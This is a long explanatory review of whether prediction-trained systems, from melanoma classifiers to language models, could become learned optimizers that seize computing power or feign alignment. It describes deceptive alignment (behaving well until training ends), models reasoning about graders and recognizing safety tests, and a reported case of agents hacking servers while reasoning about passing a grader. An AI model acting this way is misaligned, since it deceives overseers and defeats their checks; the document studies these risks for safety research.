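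The second problem is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agents to maximize only the current step's reward, so the intended behavior was to defect. The agents defected when trained without an outer loop, but population-based training often led them to cooperate.

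In one variant, the behavior appeared without an outer loop. An agent trained by Q-learning, with no weight on future rewards, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. The agent usually repeats its last move, so when it cooperates, it is usually also collecting the reward for having just cooperated. Its records therefore make cooperation look better than it is. The agent learned to cooperate only from a specially chosen starting point, and otherwise it always learned to defect. Even so, removing the outer loop doesn't guarantee that a learner will ignore its effects on its own data.

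Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving the learners between copies of the environment. If a learner makes the next step easier, another learner benefits, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the first one. This reduced the behavior to nearly its level without an outer loop, although with 10 learners and the shortest interval, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

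Their last experiment simulates a news recommender that tries to predict what each user will click. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing an article makes a user more interested in that topic, and how often users come back depends on how much they like what they see. The recommender can therefore become more accurate either by learning users' tastes or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. The researchers ran 20 trials of 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training.

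With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but the user base and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The outer loop caused more change than ordinary training among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and less among those below. This fits Armstrong's suggestion that weak systems fail to find such strategies, and is slight evidence that improvement can make the problem worse. But the researchers had built the drift into the simulated world, so the experiment shows only that an outer loop can speed it up. Context swapping didn't help, probably because the copies of the environment diverged.

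### Real recommender systems

Real recommenders change what people do. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair in which 95% of customers saw personalized recommendations and 5% saw popular items instead. The personalized recommendations led to more searches and clicks and made a purchase more likely.

Companies also run outer loops around these systems by testing changes on live users and keeping the ones that work. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports an experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles of one kind, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer of the others. Netflix routinely runs experiments that change what people see by about as much, for example to test improvements to its algorithm. So commercial products contain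 both ingredients of Krueger and colleagues' simulation, which are data that depend on the output and selection between versions.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, traced the feedback in a large field experiment on a short-video platform. The platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use, but late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effect lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. The researchers attribute this to forced exploration, meaning that the campaign promoted content that turned out to have a lot of unmet demand, and the recommender learned from the response something it would not have learned from users' routine behavior.

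None of this shows that a commercial recommender has learned to change people's tastes because that makes them easier to predict. High engagement may just mean that the system found what people already wanted. In many cases the score also rewards influence directly. A commenter on Armstrong's post made this point about YouTube, arguing that a system that learns which videos keep people watching will recommend the addictive ones even if it learns only from past examples.

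### From easier patients to other people's servers

In medicine, predictions are often meant to change what happens. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a patient's chance of a disease in order to prevent it. If a melanoma classifier keeps learning from the clinic that uses it, an outer loop around it could select for something harmful even if the classifier never gains any computing power.

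A clinic might see 1,000 suspicious moles, 900 of them fairly clear and 100 difficult, and learn the true diagnosis only when a doctor takes a biopsy. One version of the classifier misclassifies 2% of the clear moles and 30% of the difficult ones, and its scores lead doctors to biopsy them all. Its recorded error is (18 + 30)/1,000, or 4.8%. Another version is equally good on the clear moles but gives every difficult one a low score, so doctors don't biopsy those. Its recorded error is 18/900, or 2%. An outer loop that compares recorded errors will keep the second version, and the melanomas among the difficult moles will not appear in the records. The clinic could catch this by following up a random sample of low-scoring moles.

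Selection can find this strategy because classifiers already output low scores. They don't already seize servers, and an outer loop can't copy a behavior that no version has shown, however long it runs. The sleep-reminder experiment is a mild real-world example of the same limit, since the recommender learned about the promoted content only after people outside the system had pushed it to users.

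An outer loop that varies training programs has more ways to gain computing power, because programs can use a network. But a strategy for seizing computers has to appear by chance before selection can keep it. Suppose a break-in takes five steps, and a random change to the program has a one in a thousand chance of getting each step right. If nothing improves until all five are in place, the chance per attempt is one in 10^15. With 100 attempts per contest, as Tam and colleagues allowed, success would take about ten trillion contests. If each step improved the score, selection could keep them one at a time, and about 5,000 attempts would be enough. Most break-ins resemble the first case, since half a break-in provides no computing power. The script that spread its jobs onto another department's machines needed only one bug, because nobody had secured those machines. So blind selection is much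 more likely to produce careless use of unsecured machines than a break-in.

For training to reward seizing computing power, the extra power must also benefit the version that seized it. If it went into a pool that all versions share, every score would rise together and selection would not favor that version, much as in context swapping. The gain must also come before the outer loop compares versions, and the score must not penalize the use of extra machines or the trouble caused when their owners notice. An engineer can remove most of the reward by giving every version the same measured amount of computing and disqualifying any that exceeds it.

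These odds assume that the changes to the programs are random. They could be much higher if whatever writes the programs can draw on existing knowledge of how computers and break-ins work.

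## Whether anything inside a classifier would know that its computations have outside effects

To plan to seize a server, some part of a system must represent that the system's own computations can change things outside the program. Blind selection does not require this knowledge.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a goal-directed process inside a predictor probably wouldn't know that its computations have outside effects. Their paper is about imitation learners, which learn from records of human behavior to predict what a person would do next. A language model that learns to continue human text is one example. A melanoma classifier predicts diagnoses rather than human actions, so only some of the paper's arguments apply to it.

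### Which arguments carry over to other classifiers

The paper's basic argument doesn't carry over to imitation learners, because training pushes them to imitate humans well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. An imitation learner that took total control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation.

When someone posted Cohen and Hutter's preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Matthew objected that people have never taken over the world because they couldn't, so we can infer little from that about what they would do if they could. The person who posted it replied that few people want that much power, and that somebody with $10 million has little reason to gamble it for a chance at $10 trillion. Matthew answered that it would be surprising if fewer than 10% of people would take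 the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could. He still thought imitation learners were probably safe, but his reason was that they wouldn't become powerful enough to be dangerous.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives some support for that reason. It says there is no reason to believe that pure imitation would take a system beyond the abilities of the people it imitates. But a melanoma classifier whose labels come from biopsies can become better at diagnosis than any of the doctors who took the photographs.

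Predicting people may require machinery for planning. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger suggested that an imitator might learn people's way of planning slightly wrong. For example, a person may plan only a few steps ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. Krueger was quite unsure how much this matters. Cohen and Hutter reply that nothing in the training data looks like taking over the world to guarantee a result. They also argue that a model would be needlessly complicated if it predicted ordinary human behavior in most situations and perfect planning in a few.

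Krueger's worry hardly applies to moles, because no planning process decides whether a mole is malignant.

The paper's arguments about goal-directed processes that might arise inside a predictor do apply to a classifier, because they depend much less on what the system predicts.

### Two models that fit the same past

Cohen and Hutter consider Yudkowsky's argument that good prediction requires decisions about how to think, and that these decisions require a goal. They suppose that a predictor contains a process, which they call a subagent, that directs the predictor's attention to make the prediction accurate. To choose well, the subagent needs a world-model that estimates how accurate the prediction will be after each possible choice.

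At least two world-models would suffice for the classifier. In Model N, a choice affects only the present computation, and the model includes nothing that happens after that computation ends. In Model M, the same choice changes the state of a particular computer on Earth, and that change may affect other things.

The scheduler is the imagined melanoma program that chooses which explanation of a photograph to test next. Under Model N, the order of its tests changes some intermediate results and then the final probability. Under Model M, the order also changes the electrical state of a machine in a clinic, and some patterns of activity might affect the machine next to it.

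Both models fit everything that has happened so far. Engineers build computers so that a computation has no effect on the outside world until it produces an output. Unusual computations might still leak out through side channels, such as radio signals from the circuits, but before the first leak the subagent would have no experience of one. Cohen and Hutter add that the subagent has no use for a model of later events, since its job is over once the prediction is made.

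If the two models fit the evidence equally well, a reasoner that prefers simple explanations will favor the simpler one. A common method is to halve a model's prior probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. M then starts out about a thousand times less likely than N if it takes 10 more bits to describe, and about a billion times less likely if it takes 30 more. More data that both models predict equally well doesn't change these odds.

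One objection is that M might need hardly any extra bits, because a good predictor of human behavior already has a detailed model of Earth, including its computers, one of which is running the predictor.

Cohen and Hutter give two answers. First, a model of Earth includes what the computer actually does, but a subagent that compares its options also needs to know what would follow from choices it doesn't make. Under M, it has to find the right computer in its model of Earth and the memory that holds its choice, then replace the contents with each option in turn, whereas under N it only has to set one variable. Second, the physical laws in a world-model never determine where an agent's choices enter the model or where its observations come out, so specifying those connections always adds complexity.

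These answers show that M requires some extra bits, but not that it requires 30. Cohen and Hutter don't estimate the number. A language model can already predict what would probably happen if a clinic's screen showed 0.01 instead of 0.90, so it can reason about a computer doing something different. It lacks only a link between that computer and its own choices. An instruction stating that the model is an AI system working for a clinic might supply much of that link.

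The number of bits matters because a subagent might act on a model it considers unlikely. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that trying to exploit a side channel lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point if N is right and raises it by 9 points if M is right. The attempt is worthwhile only if the odds of M are better than 1 to 9, so a little more than 3 extra bits are enough to prevent it. If the attempt lowers accuracy by only a thousandth of a point when N is right, the threshold falls to 1 to 9,000, and preventing the attempt takes about 13 extra bits.

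The odds also change quickly once a system can see the results of its actions. Suppose a program sends a command to another machine and receives a reply that M predicted but to which N gave a probability of one in a thousand. Three such replies multiply the odds of M by a billion, which cancels a 30-bit disadvantage. An agent that runs commands on a computer gets this kind of evidence all the time, whereas training on fixed data never provides it.

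It's also unclear how well simplicity measured in bits matches the kinds of simplicity that gradient descent favors. This probably matters little for a mole classifier, because representing computers doesn't help it classify moles.

Cohen and Hutter also appeal to simplicity to answer a stranger argument, which Paul Christiano considers possibly correct but not likely. A very powerful predictor might consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings in another universe are broadcasting its data. The beings would hope that some predictor is simulating them, and would plan to insert a false value when it serves their interests. To match the data, they would have to pick our world at random from the many worlds worth influencing. Cohen and Hutter reply that it is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from one of those worlds, with no beings in between. A network of the size used for skin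 images is too small to consider either hypothesis.

### A plan that nothing carries out

In 2023, Yudkowsky gave a shorter argument about systems that imitate people. If a system can simulate a human doing means-end reasoning, or working out steps toward a goal, then some part of the system must be able to reason that way. On this view, that part will probably find that the best way to reach its goals is to gain control over people, and will then do so. Cohen and Hutter call this the rational subroutine argument.

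They reply that a planning subroutine needs a goal, a list of available actions, and an account of how those actions affect the world in order to produce a plan. If the system is predicting how someone at a keyboard would arrange to have computers manufactured, the subroutine might return the keystrokes for emailing a factory and paying it from a bank account. At that point, the plan is only a set of values in the predictor's memory, and nothing has been sent to the factory or the bank.

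Computing the plan would carry it out only if the available actions were writing values into the predictor's own memory. The subroutine would then be planning over the predictor's hardware. Imitating a person never requires this, because a person at a keyboard chooses between keystrokes. Cohen and Hutter also point out that people are fairly good planners but a bit lazy, so simulating them doesn't require a planner that would use every resource in reach.

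This reply works well for plans that stay inside the system. It is weaker if engineers connect the predicted keystrokes to a real keyboard, because a plan that reaches the output is then carried out. Safety would depend on whether a harmless person would type those keystrokes. A melanoma classifier outputs only a probability, so it would have no way to send the emails even if it somehow contained a planner.

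Another of the paper's six arguments comes from a short story by Gwern Branwen, who considers it only plausible enough to discuss. In the story, a language model starts treating its own recent outputs as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. It then predicts how such a story continues, and takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of their stories would describe a takeover without achieving one. This answer is persuasive for taking over the world but less so for taking over a server, because some people know how to break into servers and have written down how to do it.

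### Behaving well until training ends

Even if a subagent knew about the outside world, it would have to survive training. Hubinger and colleagues described how that might happen in their 2019 paper on learned optimizers, and called it deceptive alignment. The optimizer works out that training will change it if it scores badly, so it does what training rewards until training is over, and then pursues its own objective.

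Their example is a robot on a small grid that runs five times, twice in training and three times afterward. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective, and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A on both training runs, its objective stays the same, and it can reach B on all three later runs. A robot that knows all this will go to A twice and then to B.

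The argument assumes three things about the optimizer. It must care about what happens after the next change to its weights, or it has no reason to wait. It must know that something is selecting it, and roughly for what. And it must expect the threat of being changed to end eventually. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an optimizer could learn about its situation from its ordinary inputs. For example, a system that forecasts technology companies' share prices might receive data about current AI systems and work out that it is one.

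Their examples involve reinforcement learning, and they argued only that deceptive alignment could happen. Cohen and Hutter report that Hubinger considers the argument valid for any machine learning, and so reconstruct it for an imitation learner. One possible network simulates a person and outputs the result. Another contains a subagent that passes on the same simulation during training because this protects its weights from being changed. The two networks score equally well on past data.

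Cohen and Hutter first object that the second network needs beliefs that don't follow from its experience. Its subagent must believe that it is part of a program on a machine on Earth, that its outputs in training affect how its weights change, and that its outputs after training will affect the world. But it could predict just as well if it treated each computation as a brief world that ends when the answer comes out. It could receive information from outside without believing that it can send anything back. They add that a planner doesn't need a view about which part of the world it is, and that current planning programs seem to work without one.

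Hubinger and colleagues partly anticipated the point about identity in a footnote. They describe the optimizer as a series of successors linked by changes to the weights, and say it need not represent itself as one lasting thing. It would only have to learn how its current output affects its successors. But its objective would also have to include what those successors achieve, and there is no obvious reason why training on fixed data would produce such an objective.

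The second objection is that the subagent couldn't protect itself even if it had the right beliefs. Some part of the network must compute the human's likely behavior, and during training the subagent's only useful job is to let that answer through. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a scene in the television series *The Crown* where the new queen complains that her job involves no decisions. Her mother says that it is hard to have power and never use it, but Cohen and Hutter reply that a rock could do that job just as well.

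An imagined classifier with a gate shows how training would replace the subagent with something inert. One part of the network gives melanomas a probability of 0.90 and harmless moles 0.10. The subagent controls a gate that mixes this answer with an uninformative 0.5. If the mix is 98% answer, a melanoma gets 0.892, and its loss is 0.114 instead of 0.105. The loss for a harmless mole rises by the same amount. Training on each picture would therefore open the gate further, and a gate that is always open needs no subagent. Cohen and Hutter argue that training would also put the subagent's weights to better use, such as spotting exceptions.

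Hubinger and colleagues expected nearly the opposite. Once the optimizer cooperates fully with training, its objective no longer affects its outputs, so they thought training would mostly leave the objective unchanged, apart from random drift and any pressure toward shorter or faster programs. The disagreement is largely about how strong that pressure is.

A deceptive network might contain weights that affect its output only when some sign of deployment appears. Training images that lack the sign would give those weights no gradient. Many training methods shrink every weight slightly at each step unless the gradient counteracts this. At a rate of 0.01% per step, an unused weight would fall below 1% of its original size after 50,000 steps. With no shrinking, it could stay the same. It is harder to explain how gradient descent would have built such a mechanism, since the mechanism would never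 have lowered the loss.

The subagent might also share weights with the part that imitates. Cohen and Hutter compare this with a network that learns to name the subject of an image and the artist of a piece of music. If engineers stop training it on music, it gradually gets worse at naming artists as its weights adapt to images. They expect a shared subagent to fade in the same way. But they don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and nobody knows what future designs will look like.

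Both objections seem strong for a melanoma network. The first is weaker for a system trained on text about how engineers train AI, because it doesn't have to work out its situation from scratch.

### Skin images compared with text about servers

Two systems could give the same diagnosis for every mole but have learned very different things about the world. A network trained only on skin images might learn that some clinics use a particular camera, or that rulers appear next to suspicious moles, but it would not learn from those images that computers exist. For a subagent in such a network, Model M would be far more complex than a pointer to a familiar concept, because it would have to include the concept of a computer too. Much the same is true of PanDerm, although it was trained on far more skin images.

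A general language model with vision could classify the same photographs and also output a single number. But its training text covered melanoma, hospital networks, graphics processors and stolen passwords, and probably included papers about deceptive alignment. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such models often apply their general knowledge of AI to their own situation.

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on whether language models can tell when somebody changes their internal numbers. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers to zero and is mainly a training technique, so a model that recognized it would have a clue that it was in training. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each number. The researchers showed eight models two sentences, disturbed the processing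 of one, and asked which it was. With a strong enough disturbance, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

To check whether the disturbance simply drew the models toward the affected sentence whatever the question was, the researchers asked easy questions about the sentences' content, such as which one was about animals. The models still got more than 95% of these right over a wide range of disturbance strengths. Olmo 3.1 has public versions from each stage of its training, and even the version from before any fine-tuning did better than chance at finding the disturbed sentence.

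Naming the disturbance was much harder. Only two models, both from the Qwen family, got steadily better at it as the disturbances grew stronger. When the choices were "dropout" and "noise", one of them nearly always answered "dropout", recognizing noise at most 14.5% of the time. With the labels "masking" and "jitter", it recognized noise 86.7% of the time. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. According to their technical manuals, the models had never undergone either disturbance in training.

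Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a simple statistical test on a model's internal numbers could tell dropout from noise, so the puzzle is how the model connects the difference to the right word. A melanoma network that trains with dropout contains the same kind of signal, which disappears when a clinic starts using the network. But the network has no concept of training to connect the signal to. The experiment also doesn't show that any model behaves differently because of the signal. Many recent language models train without dropout.

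More direct evidence comes from what models write while they work. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1 measured how often the model reasoned about a grader, meaning whatever would score its work, when the prompt hadn't mentioned one. It did so in most of the long programming tasks at the start of reinforcement learning. The rate stayed fairly constant during that training, so the habit seems to have come mostly from earlier stages. In tasks meant to train good conduct, the rate was only about 5% by the end. Another Claude model counted the cases, and Anthropic doesn't think most of them led to cheating.

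Knowing about a grader is close to the second condition for deceptive alignment, which is that the system knows something is selecting it and roughly for what. This knowledge isn't evidence for the first condition, that the system has a lasting objective of its own. A model may mention a grader simply because it has learned that hidden tests often check its code.

Models also often recognize safety tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, which Anthropic had tested in invented situations where it could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame somebody for a financial crime. The model's output mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Anthropic chose not to publish the full results, because it didn't trust them to show what the model would do in a real case. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations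 largely distinguished tests from real use, though this had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

Researchers can partly check how much this recognition matters by suppressing it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the relevant part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to being tested or monitored. The model then cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with the suppression, it misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it. So some of the model's good behavior in tests seemed to depend on recognizing them, but apparently little of the good behavior most relevant to seizing servers did.

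In at least one case, models combined knowledge of grading with a real break-in. Fornasiere and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents kept hacking its servers while reasoning about how to pass the evaluation's grader. Those agents could run commands and see the results, so Model N didn't fit their experience. Their behavior is evidence about what general models can learn, but it provides almost no evidence about a network trained only on images of skin.

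### Knowing about outside effects without seeking them

Ignorance of the outside world is one possible protection, and the way a system is trained is another. In the Scientist AI paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, the predictor has to model the consequences of its own answers for the filter to work. The case for safety depends on training that never rewards the predictor for those consequences.

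The predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder to carry out a plan across many answers. Bengio and colleagues still worry that an optimizer hidden in the weights might give sensible explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Besides their argument about coordinated errors, they propose comparing predictors with similar losses to check whether anything available to the training process, such as gradient size, predicts which ones are dangerous. If it does, training could be favoring the dangerous ones by accident.

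A clinic can rely more on an ordinary accuracy test when the network was trained only on skin photographs than when it is a general model. The skin network can treat test pictures differently from patients' pictures only if the photographs differ, for example in lighting or camera. A general model might recognize images from a public contest, or detect that nobody has mentioned a patient. It could then score perfectly on the contest images and still behave differently in real use, if it had some reason to.

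## What researchers have found trained networks computing

An accuracy test can't tell the four imagined melanoma programs apart. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, look instead at activations, the numbers a network produces as it processes an input. Often they train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read some information from those numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers may also change some of the numbers and see whether the output changes.

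### Image classifiers

Much of the early work studied image classifiers trained on labelled photographs. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that Chris Olah and colleagues showed that neurons in convolutional networks respond to recognizable features, and that connected groups of neurons form "circuits". Another early method, Network Dissection, measured how closely each neuron's activity matched a human concept. This work labelled features thoroughly. But *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) points out that it explained how the weights produce those features for only a small part of one network, InceptionV1.

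*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) examines vision transformers. A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as patches of an image or words of a sentence, and passes information between them through components called attention heads. Earlier vision studies had mostly identified what neurons encode, without tracing how the information travels. The new study finds a sparse set of connections that the network uses to recognize a given class of image, and the researchers can use these connections to steer the network.

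A circuit in a melanoma network might similarly detect a ragged border and uneven color and combine them into a high probability of melanoma. Finding one would be good evidence that the network mostly matches patterns, but it wouldn't explain the rest of the network. None of this work reports a planner in an image classifier, though the researchers weren't looking for one. They also have no agreed standard for when an explanation is complete. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

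### Transformers that optimize while they predict

The clearest evidence that prediction training can produce a learned optimizer comes from small transformers trained on made-up problems. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) gave a transformer ten examples of a linear rule, each with an input and its answer, and asked it for the answer to a new input. Every problem used a new random rule, so the network couldn't memorize the answers and had to work out the rule from the examples, with its weights frozen.

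One way to do this is gradient descent. Suppose that the rule has a single weight w that starts at zero. One step of size η on N examples changes it by

Δw = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

so the prediction for a new input x is (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx). A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this sum. It compares the new input with each example, which gives xᵢx, and adds up the answers weighted by these comparisons.

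Suppose the rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and η is 0.3. One step of gradient descent from w = 0 raises w to 0.15 × (2 + 8) = 1.5, which gives a prediction of 4.5. The attention layer computes the same number as 0.15 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6). The right answer is 6, and a second step would bring the prediction to about 5.6. A deeper network can take more steps because each layer can carry out one.

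The researchers first built a layer by hand that performs one step of gradient descent, then trained a layer from scratch to see what it would learn. The trained layer's predictions matched those of one gradient descent step almost perfectly, including on inputs of a different size from those in training. Deeper networks learned a somewhat better method than plain gradient descent.

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) studied a task closer to a language model's. The transformers read a sequence of observations from a simulated system and predicted the next one. Gradient descent needs pairs of inputs and answers, so the researchers expected an early layer to learn to join each observation to the one before it. After training, they used a probe to recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output.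 They call the mechanism a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned optimizer.

Training can produce an optimizer even when a network's answers have no effect on its training examples, as it did with these transformers. But this optimizer solves a problem without acting on the world. It chooses among values of w by their error on the numbers in its input. As Taufeeque and colleagues say, this isn't agentic behavior. More servers wouldn't help it, because it runs a fixed number of steps.

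It is less clear that ordinary language models work this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the earlier experiments trained transformers on the very kind of problem they later tested, whereas language models learn from ordinary text and pick up the ability to learn from examples in the process. The hand-built solution would also require more than 99.99% of the numbers in some weight matrices of the language model LLaMa-7B to be zero, and far fewer of them are.

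Shen and colleagues also tested the order of the examples. A gradient step that averages over all the examples gives the same result whatever their order. When they showed LLaMa-7B eight examples in ten different orders, its predictions varied. This is strong evidence against an exact match with that form of gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out every kind of internal optimization. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

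Even transformers trained on regression may differ from the textbook algorithm on unusual inputs. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a study of adversarial attacks, which alter an input to cause an error. In that study, attacks that worked on transformers often failed on classical learning algorithms, and vice versa.

The variety of the training data affects which algorithm a network learns. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on sequences from a limited number of Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Depending on the number of chains, the networks either memorized them or learned a general method that also worked on new ones. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied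 tasks favor general procedures, although the general method here gathers statistics from the sequence and doesn't search.

A 2024 review, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, found overwhelming evidence that transformers can solve simple learning tasks by internal optimization. It found very little research on whether they solve complex tasks this way.

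### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with a search through lines of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights. It takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every legal move, so in form it is a classifier whose labels are moves instead of diagnoses.

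The network was also trained like a classifier. Engineers used supervised learning to train it to predict the results of searches that an earlier version of Leela had run while playing games, but nobody programmed the network itself to search. The loss was cross-entropy, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), and the label was the share of the search's visits that went to each move.

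From 900,000 chess puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. For each one, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that affected which move was best. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the activations for a single square from the changed board into the run on the original. If Leela then gave the correct move a much lower probability, the original activations for that square had held information that mattered to its choice of move.

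The square where the player's *second* move would land was unusually important for choosing the first. Disrupting it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers excluded two squares with an obvious role, the one they had changed and the one where the first move would land. The most important of the other squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

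They also found an attention head that often carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in this head to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect. A probe could predict where the second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. So on these puzzles, Leela doesn't rely only on features of the current position.

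Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. The test used 609 puzzles that had two roughly equal solutions. Disrupting a later move in one solution often made the first move of the other more likely, as expected if the network compares them. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, though the fourth was hard to read. Cruz couldn't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

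A newer Leela network also seems to process several moves at once. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into simpler features and found largely parallel pathways for different candidate moves. In one position where it could give checkmate immediately, the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced this to too much weight on defense. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), this network too learned by imitating recorded search statistics, not by reinforcement learning as it played.

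A network can compute the right move and still not play it. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move that each layer of the older Leela network would choose, and found 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer had the right answer but the final output didn't. The look-ahead was working normally, but the last layers favored safer moves. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The training target would have put about 93% of its weight on the correct moves, so the objective didn't cause the errors. Finding a planning algorithm in a network therefore doesn't show that its output will follow the plan.

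Other chess networks may rely more on familiar patterns. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a network with 270 million weights that plays without external search. It has a grandmaster-level rating of 2750 in standard chess, but it plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. A network using a general method of looking ahead should lose less strength, since the pieces move in almost the same way in both games.

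The Leela results show that supervised learning can produce a network that looks ahead, so being "only a classifier" doesn't guarantee that a network won't plan internally. This bears on the view that learning from fixed data gives a network no reason to act on the world, but doesn't refute it. Leela's training labels explain much of the look-ahead. Each label came from a search through later moves, so representing those moves lowered the loss. A mole's label records whether the mole is malignant, which doesn't depend on anything that happens after the diagnosis. Leela's look-ahead is also confined to the chessboard.

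### Planning in a puzzle game

The most detailed evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have mostly studied a network called DRC, which keeps a memory from one move to the next. It learned by reinforcement learning, earning 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and losing 0.1 for every step. It had no built-in model of the game and no built-in search.

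Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read, for every square, the direction in which the agent would later enter it or push a box off it. Together, these readings looked like routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The network sometimes dropped a blocked route for a longer one that worked.

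To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built 200 levels in which it could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. When they wrote the long path into the last layer's activations, the agent took it 98.8% of the time, against 27.8% when they used random directions of the same strength. In another 200 levels, they made it push a box along the longer route 80.6% of the time, against 4.1% with random directions. These results are hard to explain if the routes were only a by-product of some other computation.

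Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a similar network with only 1.29 million weights. A probe could predict how boxes would move 50 steps later with over 90% accuracy. The network sometimes walked in circles before making a move it couldn't undo. Each step lowered its score but gave it another round of computation, and its plan changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times.

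The researchers then trained a network with a small bonus for standing still. This network spent about as many steps on detours as the earlier one, but stood still for more of them, which suggests that the extra time mattered more than the movement. So training produced a simple way to get more computation. But reinforcement learning could have kept the habit by the selected route, just because it helped the network solve more levels. An ordinary melanoma classifier can't delay its answer like this.

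In a 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of how the plan forms. The network's memory consists of channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them hold planned routes. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to a random 37 of them lowered it by 41.3%, compared with only 10.5% for 37 other channels.

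Some of the weights extend a route by one square in the direction of movement, so they encode part of how moves change the board. If a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. The 2024 paper tentatively concluded that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and choosing the best. The later results make it more plausible that the network does something like a search, though one that differs from those in standard search programs.

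Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned optimizers that act as agents exist. The one they studied has a criterion that differs slightly from the training objective. The reward penalized every step, but the network's channels don't record how long a route is. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects a box to its target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

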